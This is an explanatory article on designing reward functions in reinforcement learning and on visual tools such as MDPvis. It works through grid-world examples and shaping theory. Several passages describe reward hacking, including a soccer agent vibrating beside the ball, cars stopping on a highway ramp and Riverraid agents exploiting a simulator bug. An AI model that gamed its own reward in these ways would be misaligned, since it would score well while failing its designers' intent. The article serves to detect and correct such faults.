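# Interactive visual tools for designing reward functions and policies in reinforcement learning

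## Reward functions, policies and the need to see what a reward produces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A person writes the rule that sets the rewards, and an optimisation algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The resulting behaviour is sometimes not what the person intended, and the mismatch can be hard to spot from the numbers alone. Interactive visual tools for reward design show the rule and the behaviour on one screen. When the user changes the reward, the software computes the new behaviour and displays it.

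The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a forest manager who must decide, for each fire, whether to send crews or let it burn. The state is the condition of the world at one step, here the timber and fuel on the landscape. The actions are the manager's options. The dynamics give the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and they are random because weather and fire behavior are random. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, such as timber income minus the cost of fighting the fire. An MDP also needs a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,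 which makes later rewards count for less. With yearly steps and $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward of 100 that arrives in fifty years counts as about 13 today.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One simulated run of a policy, recorded as states, actions and rewards, is a rollout (or trajectory). The return of a rollout is the sum of its discounted rewards. Because the dynamics are random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs, so policies compete on their expected return:

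$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the expectation averages over everything random in the run. An optimal policy maximizes $J$. Exact algorithms can find one for small MDPs, but not for most MDPs of practical interest. For those, developers write a simulator, sample many rollouts from it and adjust the policy in small steps towards higher sampled returns. This usually gives a good policy under the stated reward, but it can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a quite different policy would do better.

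### A reward is a specification

The designer has to express every goal through $R$, because the optimiser compares policies only by expected return. In that sense a reward function is a specification, and like a contract, it may permit behaviour that its author did not intend.

McGregor and colleagues retell a story from the computer scientist Andrew Ng about a simulated soccer player. The agent earned a reward for touching the ball, on the theory that time in possession is associated with scoring goals. It stood beside the ball and began to "vibrate", which maximized its touches, instead of taking the ball up the field.

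Suppose a touch is worth 1 point, a goal is worth 100, and an episode ends after a minute or at the first goal. An agent that dribbles to the goal with twenty touches gets 120 points, while one that taps the ball five times a second for the whole minute gets 300. Ignoring discounting, vibrating is the better policy under this reward, so an optimiser would settle on it.

McGregor and colleagues give four defensible explanations for the bug. It could be an error of specification, because the agent should not be rewarded for touching the ball. It could be an error of implementation, because the simulator let a soccer player vibrate in a way that should not be possible. It could be an error of integration, because a modest reward for touches was combined with a simulator that registers touches far too often. Or it could be an error of optimisation, if a policy that plays real soccer earns more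 than vibrating does and the search never found it.

The four answers call for different repairs, and the optimisation answer can at least be tested. If a goal were worth 1,000 points in the invented example, dribbling would earn 1,020 points and vibrating 300, so a vibrating agent would be evidence of a weak search. A designer who suspects this can write a dribbling policy by hand, run it under the same reward and compare returns. If the handwritten policy earns more, the optimiser missed a better policy. A lower return shows little, because the handwritten policy may just dribble badly.

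It is harder to think of a test that would separate specification from implementation. Removing the touch reward stops the soccer agent's vibrating, and so does fixing the physics. The proper fix depends on what the designer meant the simulated world to be. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a similar case in the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, and so collected reward without moving. The bug is plainly in the simulator, but the reward function also allows a plane to earn reward by staying still. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, gathered 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour and classed agents that game a training signal separately from agents that break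 the intended limits of their environment. They describe these categories as somewhat overlapping, and the soccer agent would fit in either.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Reward misspecification and reward hacking are different problems, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A reward function is misspecified if the behaviour that scores best on it, given the environment's dynamics, differs from what its designer wanted. The fault is in the formula, so it exists before any training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on the stated reward but fails the intended task, and it happens only if the optimiser is good enough to find such a policy.

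Pan and colleagues measured the gap between a designer's intention and the reward formula by defining two rewards: a "true" reward that represents the intention, and a "proxy" on which the agent trains. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks trained on the same proxy exploited it by stopping their car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute also grew longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

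Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies across simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and Riverraid. The true reward fell in five of them, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. They sorted the errors into three kinds. A misweighted reward has the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the proxy represents the same idea with a different quantity, such as speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways will push congestion into the side streets.

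One of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, as did four of the other five. Nine hand-built cases can't establish how often each kind of proxy fails. But a slider that adjusts reward weights can fix only misweighting, and most of the proxies that lowered the true reward here needed a different or wider measure.

How general is the hazard? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

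$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. If the owner rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom and forgets only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. So leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious in advance when.

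Skalse and colleagues also prove that, once policies may choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. That is fair, but weaker than it sounds, because the definition requires only one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order, and a given optimiser may never go near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more demanding definition, in which a policy is hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. A designer cannot use either definition to predict what a particular optimiser will do with a particular reward. Outside an experiment there is also no specified true reward to check against, so someone has to run the optimiser and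 look at the behaviour it produces.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

The usual way to follow training is to plot average reward against training time. A line that never rises suggests that the optimiser is making no progress, and a sudden collapse suggests instability. But the plot can't reveal that the reward is wrong, because it measures progress by that same reward. The soccer agent's curve would have climbed as its vibrating improved, just as it would have climbed for an agent learning to play.

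*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning in the later stages of model training, states that "the reward cannot report its own corruption." Drawing on earlier experiments, Skalse and colleagues describe how the proxy and true reward typically rise together for a while, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who saw only the proxy curve would think the run was successful. Early agreement between the two does not rule out hacking. In most of the environments that Pan and colleagues built, the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, and hacking still occurred.

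One remedy is to log a separate measure of the task, which both *What Broke & Why* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommend. The latter gives the example of a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously low. Plotting the battery level next to the reward curve would reveal this problem, but only if the designer had already thought to track the battery.

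Looking at behaviour can fill that gap. McGregor and colleagues list 26 questions that a developer might ask when testing an MDP, each paired with an operation that would help answer it, such as filtering the rollouts or comparing two sets. For the question of whether a policy inappropriately exploits modelling choices, the entry is just "Detecting this unforeseen problem requires exploration." Another question concerns averages. A policy can have a better expected return than its rival but also a higher risk of catastrophe, and comparing the rollouts can reveal this risk when a single average hides it.

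Rollouts are samples, so a rare disaster may not appear in the few that a person watches, and the person still has to recognise bad behaviour when they see it.

### The working cycle

In practice, reward design is iterative. The designer writes a reward, the optimiser computes a policy, and the simulator runs that policy to generate rollouts. The designer looks at the rollouts and compares them with expectations or with rollouts from an earlier version. The designer then revises the reward, or revises the dynamics or the optimiser's settings if the designer decides those are at fault.

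McGregor and colleagues interviewed MDP researchers and found them working this way with improvised software, in a process of "informed trial and error". The researchers generally first wrote a small program for stepping through the simulator by hand, then a visualisation of how the state develops under a policy. None of them used a general tool, which McGregor and colleagues guess was because nobody had offered one that was easy to connect to an existing simulator and optimiser. People still work by trial and error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a user study on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander in which participants changed reward weights, rewatched clips of trained agents and kept adjusting until they were satisfied.

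Software engineers would recognise the loop as testing and debugging. *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*, an earlier paper on the same project by McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, defines testing as running a program to provoke a failure, and debugging as tracing the failure to its cause and fixing it. Testing requires the developer to know which input produced which output and to compare that output with an expected one. Developers can often write down the expected output of an ordinary program, but for a reward function it tends to be the designer's mental picture of sensible soccer, parts of which the designer may discover only when an agent violates them.

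Display-only tools show the user a trained policy or a record of training. *RLInspect* (2024) presents an interactive tool for understanding the training process, and this tool appears to be display-only. Editing tools also let the user change the reward and re-optimise, that is, compute a new policy under the changed reward. MDPvis, which McGregor and colleagues built initially for wildfire policy, is an editing tool.

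Some designs fall in between. Vismon, a tool for managing an Alaskan fishery, lets the manager filter 121 management choices, but these were all computed in advance and the manager can't add more. An epidemic response tool by Afzal and colleagues, which McGregor and colleagues also describe, lets users change decisions at points along a simulated future and see how the death rate changes. Users of this tool do the optimising themselves and don't test a reward function.

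*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only ten works on visual analysis of policies, the fewest for any approach to explaining policies in its classification, and it groups MDPvis with other toolkits for analysing an agent's behaviour. That grouping makes sense for someone who wants a policy explained, but it leaves out what matters most to someone designing a reward, which is the ability to test a suspicion by editing. A display lets a user watch the soccer agent vibrate and suspect the touch reward, but an editing tool also lets the user set that reward to zero, re-optimise and watch again. If the agent still lingers beside the ball, the simulator or the search becomes a more likely cause. If the vibrating stops, the touch reward was at least part of the cause, but the simulator may also be at fault, because an agent that is able to vibrate may do so again whenever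 some other reward encourages it.

Each such test requires a new optimisation, because once the user changes the reward, the old policy's expected return is out of date and the policy may no longer be optimal.

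## How a change in the reward changes the best policy

In a small enough environment, a person can work out by hand which policy is optimal and exactly when a change to the reward makes a different policy optimal.

### A puddle, a checkpoint and twenty steps

Suppose an agent moves around a grid one cell at a time, for at most 20 steps. Each step subtracts 0.5 from the total reward. Reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the episode. A short route reaches the goal in 4 steps but crosses a puddle, which subtracts another 1. A longer route avoids the puddle but takes 8 steps. Nothing is random, rewards are not discounted, and the agent's state includes the number of steps left.

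The short route returns 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and the long one returns 10 − 4 = 6, so the optimal policy crosses the puddle. With a puddle penalty of $p$, the short route returns $8 - p$ and the long route still returns 6, so the optimal policy switches to the long route when $p$ exceeds 2. A designer who raises the penalty from 1 to 1.9 sees no change in the agent's route, but raising it to 2.1 makes the agent walk around the puddle.

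Now suppose the designer also wants the agent to visit a checkpoint, which sits in a dead end beside the start, and adds a bonus $b$ for every visit. Each visit takes two steps, there and back, which reduces the total reward by 1 before the bonus is added. An agent that makes $k$ visits and then takes the short route gets $7 + k(b-1)$. It can make at most 8 visits, because they use 16 of the 20 available steps and the short route needs the other 4. An agent that never goes to the goal can make 10.

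| Bonus $b$ | Best behaviour | Return | Return without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | straight to the goal | $7$ | 7 |
| 1 to 4.5 | 8 visits, then the goal on the last step | $8b - 1$ | −1 |
| above 4.5 | 10 visits, never reaches the goal | $10b - 10$ | −10 |

Each visit is worth the same $b - 1$, so if one is worth making, all eight are. The agent therefore jumps from no visits to eight, although the designer probably had one in mind. The behavior in the middle row is also easy to miss, because the agent still reaches the goal in every episode and its logged success rate would be 100%. The final switch depends on the last four steps, which the agent can use either to reach the goal, worth 7, or to make two more visits, worth $2b - 2$ in total.

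Changing the dynamics can flip the policy too. Take the bonus away, put the penalty back to 1, and let the puddle end the episode with probability $q$. The agent enters the puddle on its second step, so an episode that ends there returns −1 for the steps and −1 for the puddle. The short route's expected return is then

$$7(1-q) - 2q = 7 - 9q$$

and it loses to the long route once $q$ exceeds 1/9. For a general penalty the short route returns $8 - p - 9q$, and the flip comes at $p + 9q = 2$. An agent that avoids the puddle may therefore be responding to the penalty or to the danger, and its route alone doesn't tell the designer which.

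The edits also interact. A $q$ of 0.2 is enough to make the agent take the dry route. If the checkpoint is then restored with $b$ just above 1, the agent makes 6 visits and walks round the puddle, for a return of $6b$. Making 8 visits and risking the puddle returns $8b - 2.8$, which is better once $b$ passes 1.4. A larger checkpoint bonus can therefore send the agent back through the puddle at the other end of its journey, because the shorter route leaves time for two more visits. A designer who saw the agent enter the puddle would probably check the puddle penalty first, even though the checkpoint bonus caused the change.

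### Straight lines and their upper envelope

These flips follow from the algebra of expected return. Many reward functions are weighted sums of reward terms,

$$R_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

where $\phi_i$ might be 1 when the agent enters the checkpoint and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that term's weight. The expected return of a policy is then

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,f_i(\pi), \qquad f_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

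The number $f_i(\pi)$ is how much of term $i$ the policy $\pi$ collects on average, and it doesn't depend on the weights. If the user changes the weight on term $i$ and keeps the others fixed, each policy's return plotted against that weight is a straight line with slope $f_i(\pi)$. The optimal return at each weight is the highest line's value there, so its graph is the upper envelope of all the lines. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) plots this for two objectives and notes that the upper surface is piecewise linear and convex.

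When return is plotted against $b$, the checkpoint example has a flat line at 7, a line of slope 8 and a line of slope 10. The policies that make one to seven visits also have lines, which all pass through the point where $b = 1$ and the return is 7, but none of them ever rises above all the others.

As a user moves a slider, the optimal return follows this envelope. The same policy stays optimal within a segment, and another becomes optimal at a corner. The optimal return changes continuously even there, so a user who watches only the return would not notice the change in policy. Between $b = 0.99$ and $b = 1.01$, the optimal return rises from 7 to 7.08, while the episode lengthens from 4 steps to 20.

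Convexity also provides a simple check on the optimiser. As a weight rises, a line can overtake only flatter lines, so raising a term's weight can't make an optimal policy collect less of that term. If a user raises the checkpoint bonus and sees fewer visits on average, then at least one of the policies was not optimal, or there were too few rollouts to estimate the averages reliably.

Some behaviours, such as visiting the checkpoint exactly once, lie under the envelope, so no setting of the weights will select them. The 2014 survey gives an example from mining. The owner of some equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves two sets of clients, but if its yields are low enough, no pair of prices makes it the best choice. Randomising between the two specialised sites would supply both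 minerals on average. More generally, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for long-run average costs, if a user's score improves with every reduction in cost, the best policy can be a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies, where $K$ is the number of objectives.

However, a mixture may not be what the designer wanted. An agent that makes eight visits in one episode out of eight, and none in the others, averages one visit per episode but never makes exactly one. Giving the bonus only for the first visit fixes this. A single visit followed by the short route then returns $6 + b$, and no value of $b$ makes a second visit worthwhile or the goal worth abandoning.

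The envelope helps tool builders because a finite set of policies can cover every slider position. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) both call such a set a convex coverage set, meaning that it contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Three policies cover the whole range of $b$ above.

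The best policy can jump even when the reward is not a weighted sum. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies where the optimal policy is a continuous function of the whole reward function. Optimal values are always continuous in the reward. If no single reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no optimal value changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $25\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.96$. The optimal policy is continuous only where each state has a single best action and still has one under all nearby rewards. Where two actions tie for best, Xu shows that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either of them the only best action.

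When the dynamics change, the best policy also tends to stay the same over a wide range and then switch suddenly. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must outrun a treadmill to reach a room worth 10 points. Small changes in the treadmill's speed make no difference unless the speed is close to the agent's own maximum. But a policy's return is not always linear in a dynamics parameter, as it is in a reward weight. The return above was linear in $q$ only because the route crosses one puddle. With two such puddles, the chance of getting through would be $(1-q)^2$, so the return would no longer be linear.

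Designers can make the policy respond more smoothly to changes in the reward by using entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for choosing actions at random. Xu proves that this makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it also makes the policy more random. Suppose the agent picks between the two routes with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$. It takes the short route 52% of the time at a puddle penalty of 1.9 and 48% of the time at 2.1, so it no longer switches routes abruptly. But at the original penalty of 1, where the short route is clearly better, the agent still takes the long route in 27% of episodes. A designer watching only a few rollouts could mistake this for a fault in the reward.

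### Edits that leave the best policy alone

Some edits change every number on the screen and no optimal behaviour. Multiplying the whole reward function by a positive constant is the simplest, since it stretches all returns equally. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much less obvious one. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward of every transition

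$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Designers use it to give an agent hints about progress, and it works because the hints cancel. Over an episode of $N$ steps the added rewards sum to

$$\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence its starting state $s_0$. The policies keep their original order if the potential of the final state is zero, or if the episode never ends and discounting shrinks that term to zero.

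If the checkpoint has a potential of 2 and every other cell has a potential of zero, the agent gains 2 when it enters the checkpoint and loses 2 when it leaves. A loop through the checkpoint then adds only step penalties, so the agent stops looping and heads straight for the goal. For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't make the agent visit the checkpoint. A designer who wants that visit needs an edit that changes the optimal policy.

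Loops like this have occurred in real experiments. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of training an agent to ride a bicycle. The agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it kept circling its starting point, 20 to 50 metres out. In Klassen's small version, each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem by making the bonus a difference of potentials.

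The condition on the final state matters whenever a time limit can stop the agent somewhere other than the goal. If the dry-route cell two steps short of the goal has a potential of 18, an agent that passes through gains 18 on entering and loses it after leaving. But an agent that moves back and forth and is in that cell when time runs out at step 20 keeps the 18. Its return after step costs is 8, which is higher than the 7 it would get by reaching the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits the fix to Grzes, who set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In the example, this subtracts the 18 on the last step.

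Klassen's slides show that shaping subtracts the potential $\Phi(s)$ from each state's value (the expected return from that state on). A map that colours cells by value can therefore look completely different after an edit that changed no optimal action. If the potential equals the old optimal value in every state, every cell shows zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other transformation may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something more about the MDP. This result concerns transformations that must work for any dynamics. With the dynamics fixed, raising the puddle penalty from 1 to 1.9 left the optimal policy unchanged, although the edit was neither scaling nor shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve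 the optimal policies for one given set of dynamics, a larger family that includes the puddle edit. If the dynamics change so that the puddle has a 5% chance of ending the episode, the same edit does change the policy. A penalty of 1 gives $p + 9q = 1.45$ and the agent still crosses, but a penalty of 1.9 gives 2.35 and it goes round. So in a tool that lets users edit both the reward and the dynamics, a reward edit that preserved the optimal policy may stop doing so after the dynamics change, unless it was scaling or proper shaping.

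### When adding a constant matters

Adding the same constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same total. The best policy also stays the same if the agent never stops, because every policy gains $c/(1-\gamma)$. But if the agent can end the episode, the constant can change the best policy, because a positive $c$ rewards the agent for each extra step and a negative $c$ penalizes it.

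In the puddle world the short route now returns $7 + 4c$ and the dry one $6 + 8c$. Once $c$ exceeds 0.25 the dry route wins, even though the puddle penalty is unchanged. Once $c$ exceeds 0.5 the reward for each step becomes positive, and the agent takes the dry route as slowly as it can, arriving on step 20. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and finish early. It should keep alternating if every reward is +1 and leave if every reward is −1, although the two reward functions differ only by a constant.

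A designer can add a constant to the reward without changing the optimal policy if the agent, on finishing, also receives the extra reward it would have collected by continuing. This follows from the shaping formula. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding $c/(\gamma - 1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state shifts all rewards by $c$, except on moves into terminal states. On those moves the extra reward is $c/(1-\gamma)$, the same amount the agent would have collected from the constant by continuing forever. In the 20-step example, the agent would receive $c$ for each unused step when it arrives.

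*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports a toy problem in which adding a constant to the reward left the optimal policy unchanged but helped the agent find a near-optimal policy sooner. These invariance results all concern the optimal policy, so an edit that preserves it may still change what the agent learns if training stops before reaching it.

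### Hackable pairs, stated exactly

Two rewards can agree on the best policy and still rank other policies differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al.) defines a pair of rewards as hackable, relative to an environment and a chosen set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. This definition is broad because neither policy has to be optimal.

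With the checkpoint bonus at $b = 0.6$, the optimal policy ignores the checkpoint, as the designer would wish. But visiting the checkpoint twice and then taking the short route returns 6.2, while the dry route with no visits returns 6. Without the bonus, the returns are 5 and 6. The pair of rewards, with and without the bonus, is therefore hackable, because an optimiser that has settled on the dry route could switch to the double visit and increase the return with the bonus while reducing the return without it.

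When policies may randomise, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one is trivial (it gives all policies the same return). Skalse and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem, which covers any policy set that contains an open set, roughly a region where the action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction. They assume finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable, but nothing else about the dynamics.

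This follows from the same linearity that produces the envelope. A policy's expected return is the sum over states and actions of the reward times the policy's discounted visit count, so each reward function defines one direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, then wherever there is an open set of possible visit counts, some small change in them raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. This remains true among policies within any fixed distance of the optimum and among nearly deterministic policies, because both groups also contain an open set.

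The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, including the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward function and any finite set of policies whose visit counts aren't all identical, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is not equivalent to the first but is still unhackable with it. They find it by gradually changing the first reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the reward at that tie is the second reward. A slider passes through the same kind of tie at each corner of the envelope, so the second reward, like the reward at a corner, makes the choice between two policies arbitrary.

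Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats a complicated policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as seriously as a policy with high proxy reward and low true reward, although an optimiser is unlikely to find the first kind.

### Trying it in a browser

Several teaching tools let people make these edits themselves. They rely on value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation

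$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

to every state. The value of a state becomes the best available sum of immediate reward and value of where the agent lands. Starting from zero everywhere, the first sweep gives the cell beside the goal a value of 9.5. The second gives the puddle cell 9, the third gives the cell before it 7.5 once the puddle penalty comes off, and the fourth gives the start its 7.

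REINFORCEjs' *GridWorld* uses a similar procedure on a small maze with a reward of +1 in the centre and −1 in a few other cells. The user selects any cell and moves a slider to change its reward. One button updates every cell's value once, another points each cell's arrow at the neighbour with the highest value, and a third alternates these two steps until nothing changes. Colours show the values. By pressing the buttons one at a time, a student can watch the effect of a new reward spread outward from the edited cell and see which arrows turn.

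Gureckis Lab's *MDP Visualization Demo* lets the user draw an MDP instead of using a grid, with circles for states and squares for actions. The user can edit the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, and so could build the slippery puddle and look for the change in the best policy at 1/9. Animated particles travel from an action to its possible outcomes and carry values back, and the tool can highlight the best action in each state. The page suggests predicting the optimal policy before running the algorithm, which is a good habit for anyone editing a reward. However, the arrow keys change a state's reward by 1 at a time, which can skip the whole range of rewards for which a policy is best. In the example with the added constant, the agent walks briskly round the puddle only for $c$ between 0.25 and 0.5.

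Rebuilding the checkpoint example in a tool like this gives a different answer from the table. In the 20-step policy, the agent shuttles until four steps remain and then leaves. One arrow per cell can't represent this, because the best move depends on how many steps are left. If the user drops the step limit and sets $\gamma$ to 0.9, the agent goes straight to the goal for $b$ below about 1.84 and shuttles forever above it. It no longer makes eight visits and then reaches the goal on time. The user can restore that behaviour by making the step count part of the state, which requires twenty copies of the grid.

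This growth in the number of states limits these tools to small problems. According to the REINFORCEjs page, the method can comfortably handle perhaps a few thousand states and up to a few hundred actions, and it needs the exact transition probabilities, which are almost never available in practice. A 20-cell grid with a 20-step counter has 400 states. Each once-only bonus doubles that number, because the state must record whether the agent has already claimed it, so four bonuses bring the total to 6,400. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many possible states, so the method can't list them all.

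A student who has used only these tools will also have seen only exactly optimal policies. In the grid world, an arrow changes direction because the user edited the reward. On a large problem, training may stop before it finds an optimal policy, or produce a different policy on each run. When a trained policy changes after an edit, the user has to find out whether the optimal policy changed or the difference came only from training, for instance by training again under the old reward with a different random seed.

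## Editing rewards, dynamics and policies in one interface

A wildfire simulator that tracks timber and fuel across a whole landscape for decades has far too many possible states for the teaching tools to handle. McGregor and colleagues built MDPvis for problems like this, describing it first in 2015 and at greater length in 2017. It runs in a web browser, uses data from simulated rollouts, and lets the user edit the reward, dynamics and policy on one screen.

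### The controls

Three panels of editable numbers run across the top of the screen. The reward panel lists the parameters of the reward function. According to the live MDPvis page, rewards in the wildfire problem come from the volume of timber harvested, and costs come from the money spent on suppressing fires.

When the user edits a reward parameter, the interface offers one button to optimise a new policy and another to generate new rollouts. Separate buttons help because a user who doubles the timber price can generate rollouts alone to see what the old policy's behaviour is worth at the new price. The policy changes only when the user presses the optimise button.

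The model panel holds the simulator settings that the developer has exposed. These can include the effectiveness of firefighting, the number of years to simulate, the number of rollouts, and switches that turn off part of the model or trade accuracy for speed. The panel can also hold the optimiser's settings, such as its learning rate. These aren't part of the MDP, but a user who suspects the optimiser is searching poorly can change them there.

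The policy panel shows the numbers that define the current policy. For wildfire, McGregor and colleagues used a formula that resembles a logistic regression, with one coefficient for each state variable. Raising a coefficient makes the policy more likely to suppress a fire as that variable increases. The user can overwrite the coefficients and run the resulting policy without any optimisation. The panel does not suit neural network policies, because the user cannot interpret their weights, but the charts still work because they need only rollouts.

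A fourth panel keeps a history of every set of rollouts and the parameters that produced it. Beside each set are two buttons, one to reload it and one to compare it with the set on screen.

### The charts

Below the controls, a row of histograms shows how each state variable is distributed across the rollouts at one time step. Under these, fan charts show how each variable changes over time. A pale band covers the range from the smallest to the largest value at each step, with darker bands towards the median, so both the typical course and the spread are visible. When only a few rollouts remain on display, the fan chart becomes a line chart with one line per rollout. Clicking a line opens images or video of that rollout, supplied by the simulator. For wildfire, these are maps of timber and fuel that the foresters were drawing before MDPvis existed.

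The charts share their filters. If the user selects the rollouts with the most burnt land in year 30, every histogram and fan chart updates to show only those rollouts. This changes the plotted distribution of states from $P(S)$ to the conditional distribution $P(S \mid S_n \in F)$, where $n$ is the chosen time step and $F$ is the selected range. A user can then see what the landscape looked like before its worst fires, or what happened to timber income afterwards, without writing any code.

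Filtering also helps users avoid misreading fan charts. A fan chart shows percentiles computed separately at each step, so its median line may not resemble any rollout. For example, if half of the simulated forests burn in every even year and the other half in every odd year, the chart looks the same every year, even though each forest alternates between burning and not burning. Selecting the forests that burn in year 10 would show that none of them burn in year 11.

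In comparison mode, the histograms show the differences between the two sets' counts, and the fan charts show the differences between their percentile bounds. A fan chart is flat at zero when the two sets have the same bounds at every step. The parameter panels also show differences, so the user can't edit parameters during a comparison.

### Four requests

Nothing in this interface is specific to fire. MDPvis communicates with the simulator and optimiser through four web requests:

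- `initialize` fetches the list of parameters, each with a name, a description, a minimum, a maximum and a current value. The interface turns the list into input boxes.
- `rollouts` sends the current parameters and gets back the state variables at every step of every rollout.
- `optimize` sends the parameters and gets back a new policy.
- `state` fetches the full detail and images for one rollout.

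A small web server translates the requests into commands that the simulator already accepts. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2015) point out in *MDPVIS*, a short summary of the design, that developers typically write such a command-line program anyway. For the wildfire simulator, the hardest part was converting the parameters to the right data types and writing a loop to run the simulator many times.

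To test whether the design was general, McGregor and colleagues connected it to two public collections of reinforcement learning problems. From RLPy they took three problems, including a model of HIV treatment, and from OpenAI Gym they took four classic control tasks and 55 Atari games. One of the RLPy problems, Mountain Car, has an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley. A "noise" parameter is supposed to replace some of the car's actions with random ones, but with noise set to 0.2, the fan chart showed a single line with no spread. Mountain Car's own animation showed only one car at a time, so it couldn't reveal that every run was the same. The cause was a mismatch in capitalisation, which left the noise at its default value whatever the user entered. RLPy's maintainers accepted the fix a day after receiving it.

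The games were a worse fit. A Ms. Pac-Man screen can't be reduced to a few meaningful variables to plot, so McGregor and colleagues plotted how closely each frame resembled a saved image. Grid worlds are naturally drawn as grids, but the standard charts don't show the grid, which appears only in the detail view.

The four requests also limit what a user can edit. `initialize` delivers a list of numbers, so the user can change the weight on timber but can't penalize smoke unless a developer has coded a term for it and exposed the weight. The displays are less restricted, because `rollouts` can return any variable the simulator can compute, including ones that neither the reward nor the policy uses, such as smoke when there is no smoke penalty.

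### Who the tool is for

McGregor and colleagues distinguish four roles in building an MDP. Domain experts, such as a Forest Service land manager, understand the system being simulated but may not know how to program. Software developers write the simulator, and optimization researchers find the policies. Policy stakeholders are affected by those policies, such as people who own houses in the modelled forest. One person may fill several roles, and a large team may share one.

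McGregor and colleagues did not design MDPvis for stakeholders because doing so would have limited what the tool could offer other users. Even domain experts have to be willing to spend time learning what an MDP is to use it.

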